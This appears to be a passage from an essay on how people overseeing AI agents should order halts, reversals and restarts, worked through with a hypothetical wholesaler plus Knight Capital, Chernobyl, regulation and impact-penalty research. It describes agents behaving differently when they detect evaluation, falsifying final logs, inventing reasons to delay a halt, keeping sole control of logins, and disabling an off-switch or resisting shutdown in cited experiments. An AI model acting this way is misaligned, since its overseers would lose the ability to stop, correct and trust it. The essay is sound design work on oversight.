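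An agent that wants to protect its purchases could also perform well in a rehearsal and fail in the real reversal, if it can tell them apart. This is a realistic worry, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being evaluated, according to thezvi. The principals can guard against this by having someone else run the rehearsal and keep the working procedure. If the agent later reports that the real reversal is impossible, that person can carry it out, as long as the agent doesn't control the only logins.

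## In what sequence should principals give their orders?

Even when a supplier confirms that the wholesaler can still cancel, the principals' next order could change that. The ways in which orders block one another suggest a default sequence for principals who may end up wanting several of them:

1. Copy the organisation's records to a place its agents can't reach.
2. Bar new commitments.
3. Reverse what needs reversing, starting with the latest action and working backwards.
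4. Redirect the organisation.
5. Lift the limits.

A bar on new commitments prevents most of what principals fear, and it still lets the agents look things up, answer suppliers and cancel. The list omits a full halt because that would stop the agents from cancelling anything.

Nobody has tested this sequence against others in an AI-run organisation. The case for it rests on the wholesaler's arithmetic, practice in computing and industry, and what went wrong at one trading firm. Principals should therefore treat it as a starting point.

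### Records first, then a bar on commitments

Every later step uses the records, and none can recreate a lost one. Copying them usually doesn't take long. If it takes ten minutes in the middle of a working day, the wholesaler makes about four more purchases, worth $4,000, which it can cancel within 24 hours. Skipping the copy could leave 60 purchases unrecorded. The records that will disappear soonest should be copied first, so unsaved conversations with suppliers come before files on a disk.

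The principals need more than the log. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* (2026), an opinion piece, recommends finding an agent's scheduled jobs and half-finished handovers before shutting it down, and sorting them by whether anyone can undo them. A payment already sent for processing takes much longer to undo than a draft. The piece's main concern is work that isn't in any queue. For example, an agent might keep a customer's record up to date, and a separate system might read that record every Monday to prepare renewal quotes. If someone deletes the agent, the quotes still go out, but with stale figures.

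Principals have to bar new commitments before ordering the reversal of existing ones, because otherwise new commitments accumulate during the reversal. If a clerk cancels ten purchases an hour while an agent makes 25, the number outstanding grows by 15 an hour. The bar needs an exemption, because paying a supplier to release the organisation from a purchase is itself a commitment, and a bar without exceptions would block the reversal. The principals could allow cancellations of any size, and release payments up to a fixed total.

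If the principals can block purchases at a gateway between the wholesaler and its suppliers, without touching the agents or their mailboxes, they can do so before copying the records, because the block destroys none of them. They need to copy the records first only when stopping purchases would damage the records, as it would if the quickest method were to delete an account.

### Knight Capital removed the new code while it was still trading

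On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, described how this happened in its 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In the days before the malfunction, its technicians installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused an old switch, which on the eighth server turned on a function Knight had stopped using years earlier. That function no longer detected when a customer's order was complete, so it kept sending orders to the exchanges.

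Knight's staff looked for the fault while the program went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers still held the old function, so new customer orders now activated it there as well. By the time Knight stopped the program, 212 customer orders had produced more than four million trades in 154 stocks.

Going back to the previous version is a standard and often good response to a bad update. Knight's mistake was to remove the new code before stopping the trading. The trading was automatic, but people made these decisions. If they had first disconnected the program from the exchanges, removing the code would have done no damage, and the staff could have taken an hour to find the cause. The SEC also criticised Knight for having no procedures to guide its staff in such an emergency. It is unclear how much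 of the loss came after the removal, so nobody can say how much the wrong sequence alone cost.

### Latest first, unless a deadline is running

Principals should normally have actions undone in reverse order, as in a saga, because later actions tend to depend on earlier ones. If the wholesaler cancels a purchase before it cancels the lorry, the lorry may arrive at the supplier with nothing to collect.

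But the wholesaler's 200 purchases from Wednesday don't depend on one another, and each has its own cancellation deadline. The clerk starts phoning suppliers at nine on Thursday and makes ten calls an hour. She can cancel 80 purchases only if she always calls about the one whose deadline is next. If she works backwards from the latest purchase, she will have cancelled 57 by about a quarter to three, when the deadlines for all the others will have passed. The principals would then be left with 23 more purchases, or $23,000 more furniture, than if she had followed the deadlines.

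The principals can combine the two rules by treating each purchase and whatever depends on it as one bundle, choosing the bundle with the nearest deadline, and then working backwards within it.

### Redirecting and lifting the limits

Principals should order the reversal before the redirect because new work makes the old work harder to undo, as the wholesaler's promises to cafés did. However, they should roughly decide on the new plan before they order the reversal, even if they announce it afterwards, so that they don't give up something the new plan needs, such as the cold store.

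Principals should lift the limits last, because the causes of the trouble may remain. An automatic restocking routine, for instance, will buy the furniture again as soon as it can. Lifting the limits in stages would reveal any such problem while the sums are small. The wholesaler might first cap outstanding commitments at $20,000, then raise the cap to its usual $400,000 over two weeks.

The US government's order against two Anthropic models in June 2026 ended roughly this way. Perez recounts that users regained access in stages, ending on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block the safeguard bypass that had worried the government. Perez adds that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit this kind of conditional reopening.

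### When to use a different sequence

Some organisations do work that other people can't go without. Perez imagines an AI agent that diverts electricity to its own computers and so shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't restore the water immediately, because the plants need days to recover. The principals of an organisation that does such essential work should have a replacement ready before they bar or halt anything, if the harm leaves them time.

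Principals can also be right to redirect before reversing, when the old plan is causing damage every day or the new one can provide the resources for the reversal.

If the principals suspect that an agent is working against them, they should try not to warn it. A joint government advisory on computer break-ins, summarised by Security Magazine, lists common mistakes in responding to an intruder. They include acting on the affected systems too early, which lets the intruder notice and change tactics, resetting passwords pre-emptively, since the intruder probably has others, and failing to preserve logs. This advice is about human intruders, who often do nothing expensive while the defenders watch. An agent that is signing contracts costs its principals more every hour, so they should copy what they can from outside, where the agent won't notice, and then close all its routes to suppliers at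 once.

The commonest reason to depart from the default will probably be that harm is piling up too quickly to preserve anything first.

### Halt now, or preserve first?

Suppose the principals have decided on a halt and can choose between a fast one and a slow one that saves more of what a reversal would need. Let *h* be the harm the organisation does per hour until it stops, and *p* the chance that the principals will later want a reversal. The fast halt takes *t*₁ hours and leaves a reversal that would cost *c*₁. The slow halt takes *t*₂ hours and leaves one that would cost *c*₂. The slow halt is cheaper on average if

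*h* × *t*₂ + *p* × *c*₂ < *h* × *t*₁ + *p* × *c*₁

Moving the harm to one side and the savings to the other gives

*h* × (*t*₂ − *t*₁) < *p* × (*c*₁ − *c*₂)

Waiting is worthwhile only if the harm per hour multiplied by the hours of delay is less than the chance of wanting a reversal multiplied by the loss that waiting would prevent.

Suppose a halt has a 30% chance of being reversed, and reversing it would cost $200,000 if the halt took one minute and $10,000 if it took two hours. The expected reversal costs are then $60,000 and $3,000. The slower halt saves $57,000 on average but takes 119 minutes longer, so the two options break even when the delay causes about $28,700 of harm an hour.

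| Harm per hour | Expected total, one-minute halt | Expected total, two-hour halt |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $60,017 | $5,000 |
| $12,500 | $60,208 | $28,000 |
| $28,700 | $60,478 | $60,400 |
| $100,000 | $61,667 | $203,000 |

If the wholesaler makes 25 purchases an hour, can't cancel any of them, and loses half the price of each, the harm is $12,500 an hour. At that rate, the slow halt is better if the chance of a reversal is above about 13%.

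Comparing only two halts can miss a better option. Suppose a ten-minute halt would save the log and the unsent messages, but not allow time to hand over every negotiation, and would leave an expected reversal cost of $12,000. It beats the one-minute halt unless the harm exceeds $320,000 an hour, and it beats the two-hour halt unless the harm is below about $4,900. The ten-minute halt is therefore the best of the three for almost any plausible harm. The first few minutes of preserving usually save the most, so principals who think they must choose between an instant stop and an orderly one should ask what they could save in ten minutes.

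Knight Capital was losing about $10 million a minute. Letting the system run for another minute would have made sense only if it had cut the expected cost of putting things right by more than that, and nothing the staff could have saved in a minute was worth nearly that much.

The rule assumes that harm is steady, but a fault can spread. It also requires estimates of *c*₁ and *c*₂, which often have to come from the agents, who know the most but may exaggerate what a fast halt would destroy. Finally, principals must put a value on the harm, which they may be unwilling to do when lives are at risk. They can at least reduce *h* before they calculate anything. If a gateway can block new purchases within seconds, the wholesaler does little further harm while it writes up its records, and a slow wind-down is nearly always the better choice.

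### A reactor that was dangerous to shut down

The break-even rule assumes that a fast halt is available and works. Neither was true at Chernobyl in April 1986 by the time the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button. The main account is *INSAG-7* (1992), in which an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency revised its earlier findings.

The operators were reducing the reactor's power for a test. They reached half power early on 25 April and were due to continue that afternoon, but the regional electricity controller asked them to wait because the grid needed the supply. They held the reactor at half power for about nine hours and resumed the reduction after eleven at night. The night shift took over at midnight, and half an hour later the power fell almost to zero.

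A reactor produces xenon, which absorbs neutrons and builds up after a fall in power. To overcome it, the operators withdrew most of the control rods, but they reached only 200 megawatts, and the test plan called for at least 700. At 1:23 a.m., during the test, they pressed the emergency shutdown button, which sent the rods back in. Each rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbed neutrons. Rods entering from the top pushed water out of the bottom of the core and replaced it with graphite, which sped up the reaction for a few seconds. The reactor was destroyed within moments. *INSAG-7* judged that the shutdown may well have been the decisive factor.

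The delay was only part of the cause. It mattered more because it moved the test to a shift that had had little time to prepare than because of the xenon it produced. By eleven at night that xenon had largely settled, and the dangerous build-up came after the power collapsed. *INSAG-7* also puts much of the blame on the reactor's design, and reports that engineers had seen the effect of the graphite at another plant in 1983 but that the operators had not learned how serious it was.

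In other organisations too, an interrupted slowdown can leave a system in a state from which the usual halt is unsafe. Principals therefore can't assume that they can still stop safely at every point in a sequence of orders. Before each step, they should ask what would happen if they had to halt halfway through. The operators at Chernobyl didn't know what halting partway would do, although some of the reactor's designers did.

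### Stop categories and the "safe state"

Engineers who build machinery have to choose in advance how each machine will stop. The international standard *IEC 60204-1*, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, has a third category besides the immediate and controlled stops. All three translate fairly well to the wholesaler:

| Category | How the machine stops | The wholesaler's equivalent | What is left for a reversal |
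|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Immediate loss of power | Kill every agent and close every account | Only what the wholesaler had already saved |
| 1 | Controlled stop, then loss of power | Agents write up unfinished work, then lose their power and logins | Good records, but no access |
| 2 | Controlled stop, with the power left on | Agents stop buying but keep running, with their logins | Good records and access |

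A category 2 stop best preserves the ability to reverse course, and it closely resembles a bar on new commitments. But the standard doesn't accept category 2 for an emergency stop, because a machine that still has power could start moving again, just as an agent that still has its logins could start buying again. Principals therefore need a category 2 stop for ordinary doubts and a category 0 or 1 stop for emergencies, and somebody has to decide in advance which situations call for each. Escalator operators already make a similar distinction. According to Perez, they use a "glide stop" that slows the steps gradually for routine reasons, while the red button stops the steps at once and can throw riders off balance.

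European law contains a similar but vaguer idea. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that allows it "to come to a halt in a safe state". Perez points out that the Act does not define a safe state or specify who may order a halt and on what evidence.

A mechanical press is probably in a safe state when nothing moves. That definition would suit the wholesaler poorly, because deliveries can keep arriving and deadlines can keep passing while the firm is completely still and nobody is there to answer the phone. A better definition for a trading firm would be that it can't make new commitments, its records are complete, and somebody can still cancel whatever can be cancelled. A one-second halt that closes every account would meet the first condition but could fail the other two.

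### What US lawmakers and agencies have proposed

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts, and shut the model down. If the homeland security secretary determined that a serious incident had occurred, the secretary could order a company to take proportionate action, including any of these steps.

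In writing the detailed rules, the secretary would also have to consider gentler measures, such as limiting a model's speed, its users' access or its computing power. The list also includes disabling a capability, suspending the model, shutting it down, and moving operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. The bill presents these measures as options and sets no sequence for using them. The move to a backup is listed last, after the shutdown, but a hospital that relied on the model would need it first. The list doesn't include an order to reverse what a model has done in the world.

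A company that received an emergency order would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its telemetry (the data it reports while running) "as soon as practicable". It would have to notify users and confirm that it had carried out the order by the same deadline. The bill doesn't require the company to preserve the weights and telemetry before stopping the model. Defying an order could bring penalties of up to $20 million a day, which gives the company a reason to act quickly.

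These provisions would do more to preserve evidence than to preserve the means of undoing what a model did. A model's weights may help investigators learn why it bought 600 lots of furniture, but to cancel the purchases the wholesaler needs its suppliers' confirmations and its own logins. The bill also wouldn't apply to the wholesaler, because it covers only companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from an AI system that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. It would apply to the company that supplies the wholesaler's model. If the secretary ordered that company to stop the model, all the wholesaler's agents would stop at once, perhaps before anyone told its principals. A firm that depends on a single supplier's model therefore has to prepare for halts that its own principals didn't order.

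Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with the Republican Nathaniel Moran. On 26 November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in January.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) is voluntary US guidance that sets out ten practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions nobody told them to take, including unauthorised financial transactions. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, but it may also apply to those that deploy them.

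Practice 5 is to collect, retain and analyse evidence, and practice 6 is to "mitigate and shut down undesired activity". The numbering only weakly supports preserving evidence first, because the agencies don't present it as an order of action and ask organisations to apply the practices continuously throughout an incident. Some of their advice on preparation is more useful. They recommend a written policy that sets out the response to each defined scenario, with software to enforce it and drills to practise it. Principals could use such a policy to settle the sequence while they are calm.

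The National Law Review summarises the practices on evidence and shutdown in more detail. Organisations should keep the weights, the logs and records of any actions that an agent attempted but a control rejected, as far as an investigation needs them. They should automatically shut down the runs involved, pause similar agents and revoke the credentials that the agents accessed. Pausing similar agents is a sensible middle course, because it stops the harm and leaves them available for questions. Revoking credentials, however, could remove the means of cancelling a purchase. Before restarting, organisations should confirm that their monitoring and shutdown mechanisms work, and check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. The wholesaler could do this by testing Wednesday's purchases against its new limits.

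The agencies also want shutdown policies for cases where a monitor fails or someone tampers with it, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The records are already unreliable in such cases, so delaying shutdown to save them may achieve very little.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its main incident-response handbook to cover AI agents, after workshop participants warned that agents' failures may unfold faster than people can respond. Perez examined 40 existing laws, policies and company frameworks on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to resume.

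### Who may delay a halt?

A rule for when to wait is of little use unless somebody has the authority to apply it. One view is that nobody should have that authority, because an agent that may weigh a halt order against other considerations may find some that outweigh it. Perez describes a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that, on an ordinary scale of rewards, no finite penalty is large enough to guarantee that an agent will never evade a shutdown. They conclude that designers must rank the stop command above every other goal.

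Some evidence also suggests that people stop too rarely. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents of AI harm Perez analysed, nobody stopped the system, although two AI models classified the incidents and in some of them no stop was possible. Perez also cites an aviation study in which pilots broke off only about 3% of the unstable landing approaches they were required to abandon.

But a ban on delay doesn't remove the need for an orderly stop. Benavoli and colleagues' solution works only if the system around the agent can handle the change to a safe state, so somebody else has to manage the stop. Similarly, under US workplace law, a court that halts a dangerous operation must still let in the people needed to close it down safely.

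Another answer is to let the organisation delay for a fixed time, such as 60 seconds, during which its agents can write records but can't buy, pay, delete or schedule anything. The delay is useful because the agents know best what is half finished, and they can write it down faster than a principal can ask. The restriction on actions is needed because the faulty agent that makes 50 purchases a second could otherwise make 3,000 in that minute, worth $3 million.

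Something outside the agents has to enforce it. In the experiments by Schlatter and colleagues that Perez cites, most models became more likely to resist shutdown when the researchers moved the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that are supposed to rank above a user's requests. A timer that cuts the power after 60 seconds doesn't depend on how the model interprets its instructions.

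The remaining possibility is that only the principal may grant a delay. This would help in applying the break-even rule, because agents can estimate the harm per hour and the cost of a later reversal, but only principals know how likely they are to want one. However, people respond slowly, and not at all while asleep, so an organisation might wait longer for permission to preserve its records than preserving them would take.

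The principals can reduce that problem by deciding how to treat an unanswered request. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a company could ask the secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime, and the request would count as denied if the secretary didn't reply within five days. An organisation could apply the same rule over a shorter period, so that an agent that asks for two hours has to stop if it gets no reply within its one-minute grace period.

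For a firm like the wholesaler, it seems best to give the agents a short, fixed period to write up their work, use software to block them from doing anything else in that time, and require a principal's explicit consent for any longer delay. Principals who already have reason to distrust the agents should withdraw even the fixed period. A firm can give many more people the power to stop the agents than the power to delay a stop. Perez notes that after a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to give every employee the authority to recommend a shutdown, and the operator in charge of each unit the authority to order one.

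### Letting outsiders keep the records

A dishonest agent can abuse any permitted delay. Even if software stops it from buying, it could falsify its final account or ask for the full two hours every time, with a plausible story about what an immediate halt would destroy.

The best reply is to have a bank, an auditor or the principals hold a live copy of the log, which removes the need for the delay. Suppliers' own records can back it up. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at a security company, recommends relying on the logs of the systems that receive an agent's actions, keeping those logs out of the agent's reach, and treating the agent's account of itself as a claim to check. The wholesaler could have suppliers send a second copy of every confirmation to a mailbox that only the principals can open. If the agent omitted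 60 purchases from its log, those confirmations would contradict it within seconds of each purchase.

Outsiders have to keep these records long enough. The same article reports that a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days, and that OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened. A supplier that deletes its logs after 30 days could not have helped in either case. Long retention is also risky, because the records may contain customers' data or trade secrets. The National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the new guidance with their privacy duties and deletion schedules before an incident.

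Outside records don't show the agents' reasons or keep cancellation windows open, but the principals can at least deal with lost access by holding their own spare logins that allow only cancellations.

With those arrangements in place, an agent has few honest reasons to ask for a delay before halting. One is that it may be partway through a job that would be dangerous to abandon, such as moving a hospital's orders from one supplier to another. The principals can list such jobs in advance, with a time limit for each, and refuse any other request for delay.

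## How should speed be weighed against preserved options in a score?

If principals judge agents only by how fast they halt, the agents have a reason never to ask for a delay, even when they are halfway through moving a hospital's purchases from one supplier to another. Principals who also care about later orders have to score whether agents can still carry them out, and decide how much speed to give up for that. Nobody appears to have scored an AI-run organisation this way, so the case for any scoring rule rests on arithmetic, economic theory, hospital data and small experiments with single agents.

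### A measure of preserved options

Suppose an organisation has obeyed order *A*. For every other order *B*, its preserved share is

*r*(*B*) = cost of carrying out *B* before obeying *A* ÷ cost of carrying out *B* afterwards

The share is 1 if *B* costs the same as before. It is 0 if *B* has become impossible, because its cost is then infinite. If *B* now costs less, principals should cap the share at 1 so that a gain on one order can't hide a loss on another.

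When the wholesaler switched to fitting out café terraces, the cost of reversing its 600 furniture purchases rose from $6,000 to $62,000, so the preserved share fell to about 0.10. If it had held the furniture back until Friday, the cost would have stayed at $6,000 and the share at 1.

Some orders matter more than others. Principals can weight each one by multiplying the chance that they will give it by what they would lose if it were impossible, then scaling the results to add up to 1. Apart from the cost of reversal, the figures here are invented:

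| Order that might follow | Cost before | Cost after | Preserved share | Chance | Loss if impossible | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | $500 | $500 | 1 | 10% | $300,000 | 0.3 |
| Throttle | $1,000 | $2,000 | 0.5 | 20% | $50,000 | 0.1 |
| Reverse | $6,000 | $62,000 | 0.10 | 30% | $200,000 | 0.6 |

The options score is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.10, or about 0.41. A plain average would be 0.53, which is too high for the redirect because it did the most damage to the most important order.

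A ratio doesn't reflect the size of the sums. If cancelling a purchase costs ten cents online and a dollar by phone, losing the online option gives a share of 0.1, the same as the terrace plan's. Principals can avoid such false alarms by treating every cost below, say, $500 as $500.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Speed needs a score from 0 to 1 as well. One choice is the target time divided by the actual time, with a maximum of 1. Suppose three organisations receive the same halt order, with a target of one minute:

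| Organisation | Time to halt | Speed | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 seconds | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Y | 100 seconds | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Z | 71 seconds | 0.85 | 0.6 |

The simplest rule is a weighted sum. If speed has weight *w* and options have weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

- X: 0.2 + 0.8*w*
- Y: 0.8 − 0.2*w*
- Z: 0.6 + 0.25*w*

Y ranks first when *w* is below 0.44, Z between 0.44 and 0.73, and X above that. To choose *w*, principals need to know how much of the options score they would give up for a little more speed, which depends on how they constructed the scores. With equal weights, Z ranks first. But if the speed score falls steadily from 1 for an instant halt to 0 at ten minutes, the speed scores become 0.90 for X, 0.88 for Z and 0.83 for Y, and Y ranks first with the same weights and halting times.

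A weighted sum can also pass over a reasonable compromise. Suppose a fourth organisation, V, scores 0.9 on speed and 0.4 on options. V is faster than Z and preserves more options than X, but no value of *w* ranks it first.

V would win under a minimum standard that picked the fastest organisation with at least 0.4 on options. This rule requires principals to know the lowest score they can accept on each measure, which they can often work out from a deadline or a budget. Its weakness is that an organisation at 0.39 fails, while one at 0.9 gets no more credit than one at 0.4. Principals should also apply the minimum to each important order separately, because the terrace plan would pass a minimum of 0.4 on the overall options score even though reversal now costs ten times as much.

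*POLAR* sets a minimum reversibility score for single actions and refuses any that scores below 0.80. In simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, it raised the average task score in only eight of 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models did better on the airline tasks, but Qwen3.5-27B's score on the retail tasks fell from 0.38 to 0.17. Task scores don't measure the harm that the refusals prevented, so these results are better evidence of a strict minimum's drawbacks than of its benefits.

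The third rule converts everything into money:

expected loss = *h* × *t* + Σ *p*(*B*) × *c*(*B*)

Here *h* is the harm per minute until the organisation stops, *t* is the number of minutes it takes to stop, *p*(*B*) is the chance that principals will later order *B*, and *c*(*B*) is what *B* would then cost. Principals need the same estimates for the break-even rule. Suppose the only later order that matters is reversal, and there is a 30% chance that principals will order it. Reversal would have cost $10,000 before the halt, but afterwards it costs $50,000 at X, $12,500 at Y and about $16,700 at Z. Y has the lowest expected loss if the harm is below about $2,600 a minute, and X has the lowest only if the harm is above about $54,500 a minute. If the wholesaler buys at its normal pace and the goods lose half their value, the harm is about $200 a minute, so its principals should prefer Y.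 Knight Capital was losing about $10 million a minute, which would favour X.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) describes software that charges an AI agent a toll, in money, before each action. The toll equals the risk of loss from the action minus the risk from a safe default, such as saving an email as a draft. The agent pays tolls from a budget, and if a cautious estimate of the next toll exceeds what is left, the software blocks the action, substitutes the default or asks a person.

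Chen also proves that an agent can't lower its total toll by splitting a large action into small ones, provided the toll depends only on its total exposure. Suppose the total toll is $1,000 times the square of the wholesaler's commitments, counted in units of $100,000. The toll on a single $400,000 contract is $16,000. Four $100,000 contracts signed in turn incur tolls of $1,000, $3,000, $5,000 and $7,000, which also total $16,000. But the wholesaler pays only $4,000 if it signs them through four companies that the software treats as unrelated. The paper is purely theoretical, and its guarantees depend on good estimates of the losses.

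For most principals, it seems best to set a firm time limit and a minimum for each important order, then use money estimates to choose among whatever passes. The minimums limit the damage if the estimates are wrong.

### Why an option has value before anyone uses it

Most preserved options will never be used, so principals may wonder why they should give up speed to keep them. Economists answered this for decisions that permanently damage the environment. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in separate work the same year, showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should be more reluctant to do something irreversible than simply comparing average costs and benefits would suggest.

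An example with two periods shows why. On Wednesday the wholesaler has 200 purchases that it can still cancel for free. There is a 70% chance that the furniture will sell at a profit of $60,000, and a 30% chance that it won't sell, in which case the wholesaler loses $100,000. If the principals had to decide on Wednesday, they would keep the purchases, because the average result is

0.7 × $60,000 − 0.3 × $100,000 = $12,000

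Since they don't intend to cancel, the right to cancel may look worthless. But suppose a large customer will announce on Thursday morning whether it wants the furniture. Principals who can still cancel then will keep the purchases after good news and cancel after bad news, so their average result is

0.7 × $60,000 + 0.3 × $0 = $42,000

The right to cancel is therefore worth $30,000 on Wednesday, although there is a 70% chance that they won't use it. If a slower halt would preserve that right for an extra $5,000, they should choose it. The $30,000 equals the chance of wanting to cancel multiplied by the loss if cancelling were impossible, and the options score weights each order in the same way.

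All of this value comes from the chance to learn the customer's decision before the cancellation windows close. If the customer will announce it only after that, the principals will keep the purchases anyway, so the right to cancel is worth nothing.

The result is also less certain when the choice is how much to commit rather than whether to. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than economists had thought, but fails for people who are very reluctant to accept less now for more later.

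### Penalties for closing off the future

AI researchers have tried to build the value of options into reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a numerical reward. An agent rewarded only for crossing a room quickly will walk through a vase that stands in its way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the options the agent has lost:

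*d* = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

*S* is the set of all possible states *x* of the agent's world, *s* is the current state, and *s*′ is a baseline state for comparison. *R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. It is 1 if the agent is already at *x*, smaller the more steps the agent needs to get there, and 0 if the agent can't reach *x*.

Suppose there are four states, with reachabilities of 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 from the baseline and 0.9, 1, 0.4 and 0 from the current state. The first, third and fourth reachabilities have fallen, by 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, and the penalty is the sum of these drops divided by four, or 0.35. The agent gets no credit for the second state becoming easier to reach.

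Simpler penalties had depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases was no larger than for breaking one. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a box blocked the agent's path. The agent with the simpler penalty pushed the box into a corner, where it was stuck for good, while the agent with relative reachability took a slightly longer route and pushed the box aside.

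Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, count goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action *a* in state *s* by

Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

where *Qᵢ* is the most reward the agent could expect if it went on to pursue goal *i*, and ∅ means doing nothing. Designers may discover later that they gave the agent the wrong goal. An agent that has broken expensive equipment is less able to pursue many goals, probably including the right one. By protecting its ability to pursue a range of goals, it can often protect the right one without knowing what it is. In small grid worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects.

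Principals who don't know their next order are in a similar position to those designers. But the grid worlds had no contracts or suppliers, and nobody would ever order most goals chosen at random for a firm. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by importance, and the options score weights orders in the same way.

Turner and colleagues penalise gains in ability as well as losses, to discourage an agent from preventing its own shutdown. In one test, the agent could reach its goal only by disabling its off-switch. An agent penalised only for losses disabled the switch, because staying on didn't reduce its abilities, while an agent penalised for both left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage an agent from making useful changes.

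*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. Relative reachability does too, because it counts the states the agent itself can reach. A purchasing agent with sole control of the supplier logins keeps all of its options, but its principals can cancel only as long as it cooperates. An options score should therefore count the money and effort the principals would need to get an order carried out, including when they have to give the work to somebody else.

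### Choosing a baseline

The options score also needs a baseline. As in the definition of foreclosure, the fairest baseline is how hard it would have been to comply with order *B* at the same later moment if nobody had given order *A*. Principals can't observe this, so they have to estimate it.

Researchers have found that each of the usual baselines gives agents a reason to do something strange:

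| Baseline | Bad incentive | What the wholesaler might do |
|---|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | Prevent changes made by others | Stop a rival from renting a warehouse that its principals might want |
| The world if the agent had never acted | Undo the task after collecting the reward | Halt, collect its speed score and start up again |
| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Ignore harm it has already set in motion | Leave an automatic restocking routine running |

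In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, an agent scored by comparison with the starting state took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. An agent scored by comparison with what would have happened if it had never acted rescued a vase from a belt, collected its reward, and then put the vase back to be smashed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removed both incentives.

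Resetting the baseline at every step creates a problem, which *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* illustrates with an agent that opens a door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will break a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it later closes it, so it has no reason to close it. The paper recommends going back to a baseline that starts at the beginning of the task.

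Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) reply in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that this brings back the problem of the rescued vase, and that no existing baseline encourages the agent to close the door without also encouraging it to smash the vase. They add that doing nothing isn't always safe, since a car will crash if its driver does nothing on a motorway. The wholesaler's principals can at least score persistence as well as speed, to deal with an organisation that halts and then restarts.

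Choosing the weight of the penalty is also hard. Designers often start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does its job. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be so narrow that a single reduction takes the agent from doing nothing to causing damage. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) have software raise the weight after each bad outcome and lower it after good ones. This method needs far more outcomes than a firm that halts twice a year can supply.

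### What happens when only speed is easy to measure

Commercial building contracts often reward builders for finishing on time, but home renovation contracts rarely do, even though renovation delays are common and disruptive. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, attribute the difference to how well the customer can check quality. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor it, but a homeowner who pays for speed may get less attention to detail, which is hard to write into a contract.

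In one principal-agent model, an agent divides its effort between a task that the principal can measure and one that she can't. For a fixed wage, the agent will do a certain amount of work and divide it as she wishes, because it has no preference between the tasks. If she pays any bonus for the measured task, the agent puts all its effort there. The best bonus is therefore zero when the other task is essential.

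The same could happen with a halt, because latency is far easier to measure than preserved options. An agent that spends ten seconds writing up its purchases stops ten seconds later, so rewarding each second saved also rewards skipping the write-up. Principals should still give speed some weight, because the model assumes an agent that does reasonable work without a bonus, and an AI agent that never had a reason to stop quickly might not do so.

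Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that constraints can replace bonuses when performance is hard to measure. A fixed limit of 60 seconds would be such a constraint, since an agent that can stop in 30 seconds gains nothing by stopping in 20. They also recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. The wholesaler could use one program to stop the agents and judge it on speed, and use another to keep the log up to date, with no reward for speed.

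The conflict disappears if halting and logging help each other. An agent with a complete log can find everything it has to stop, so rewarding fast and complete halts might also improve the log. Nobody seems to have measured whether the two tasks help each other more than they conflict in AI agents.

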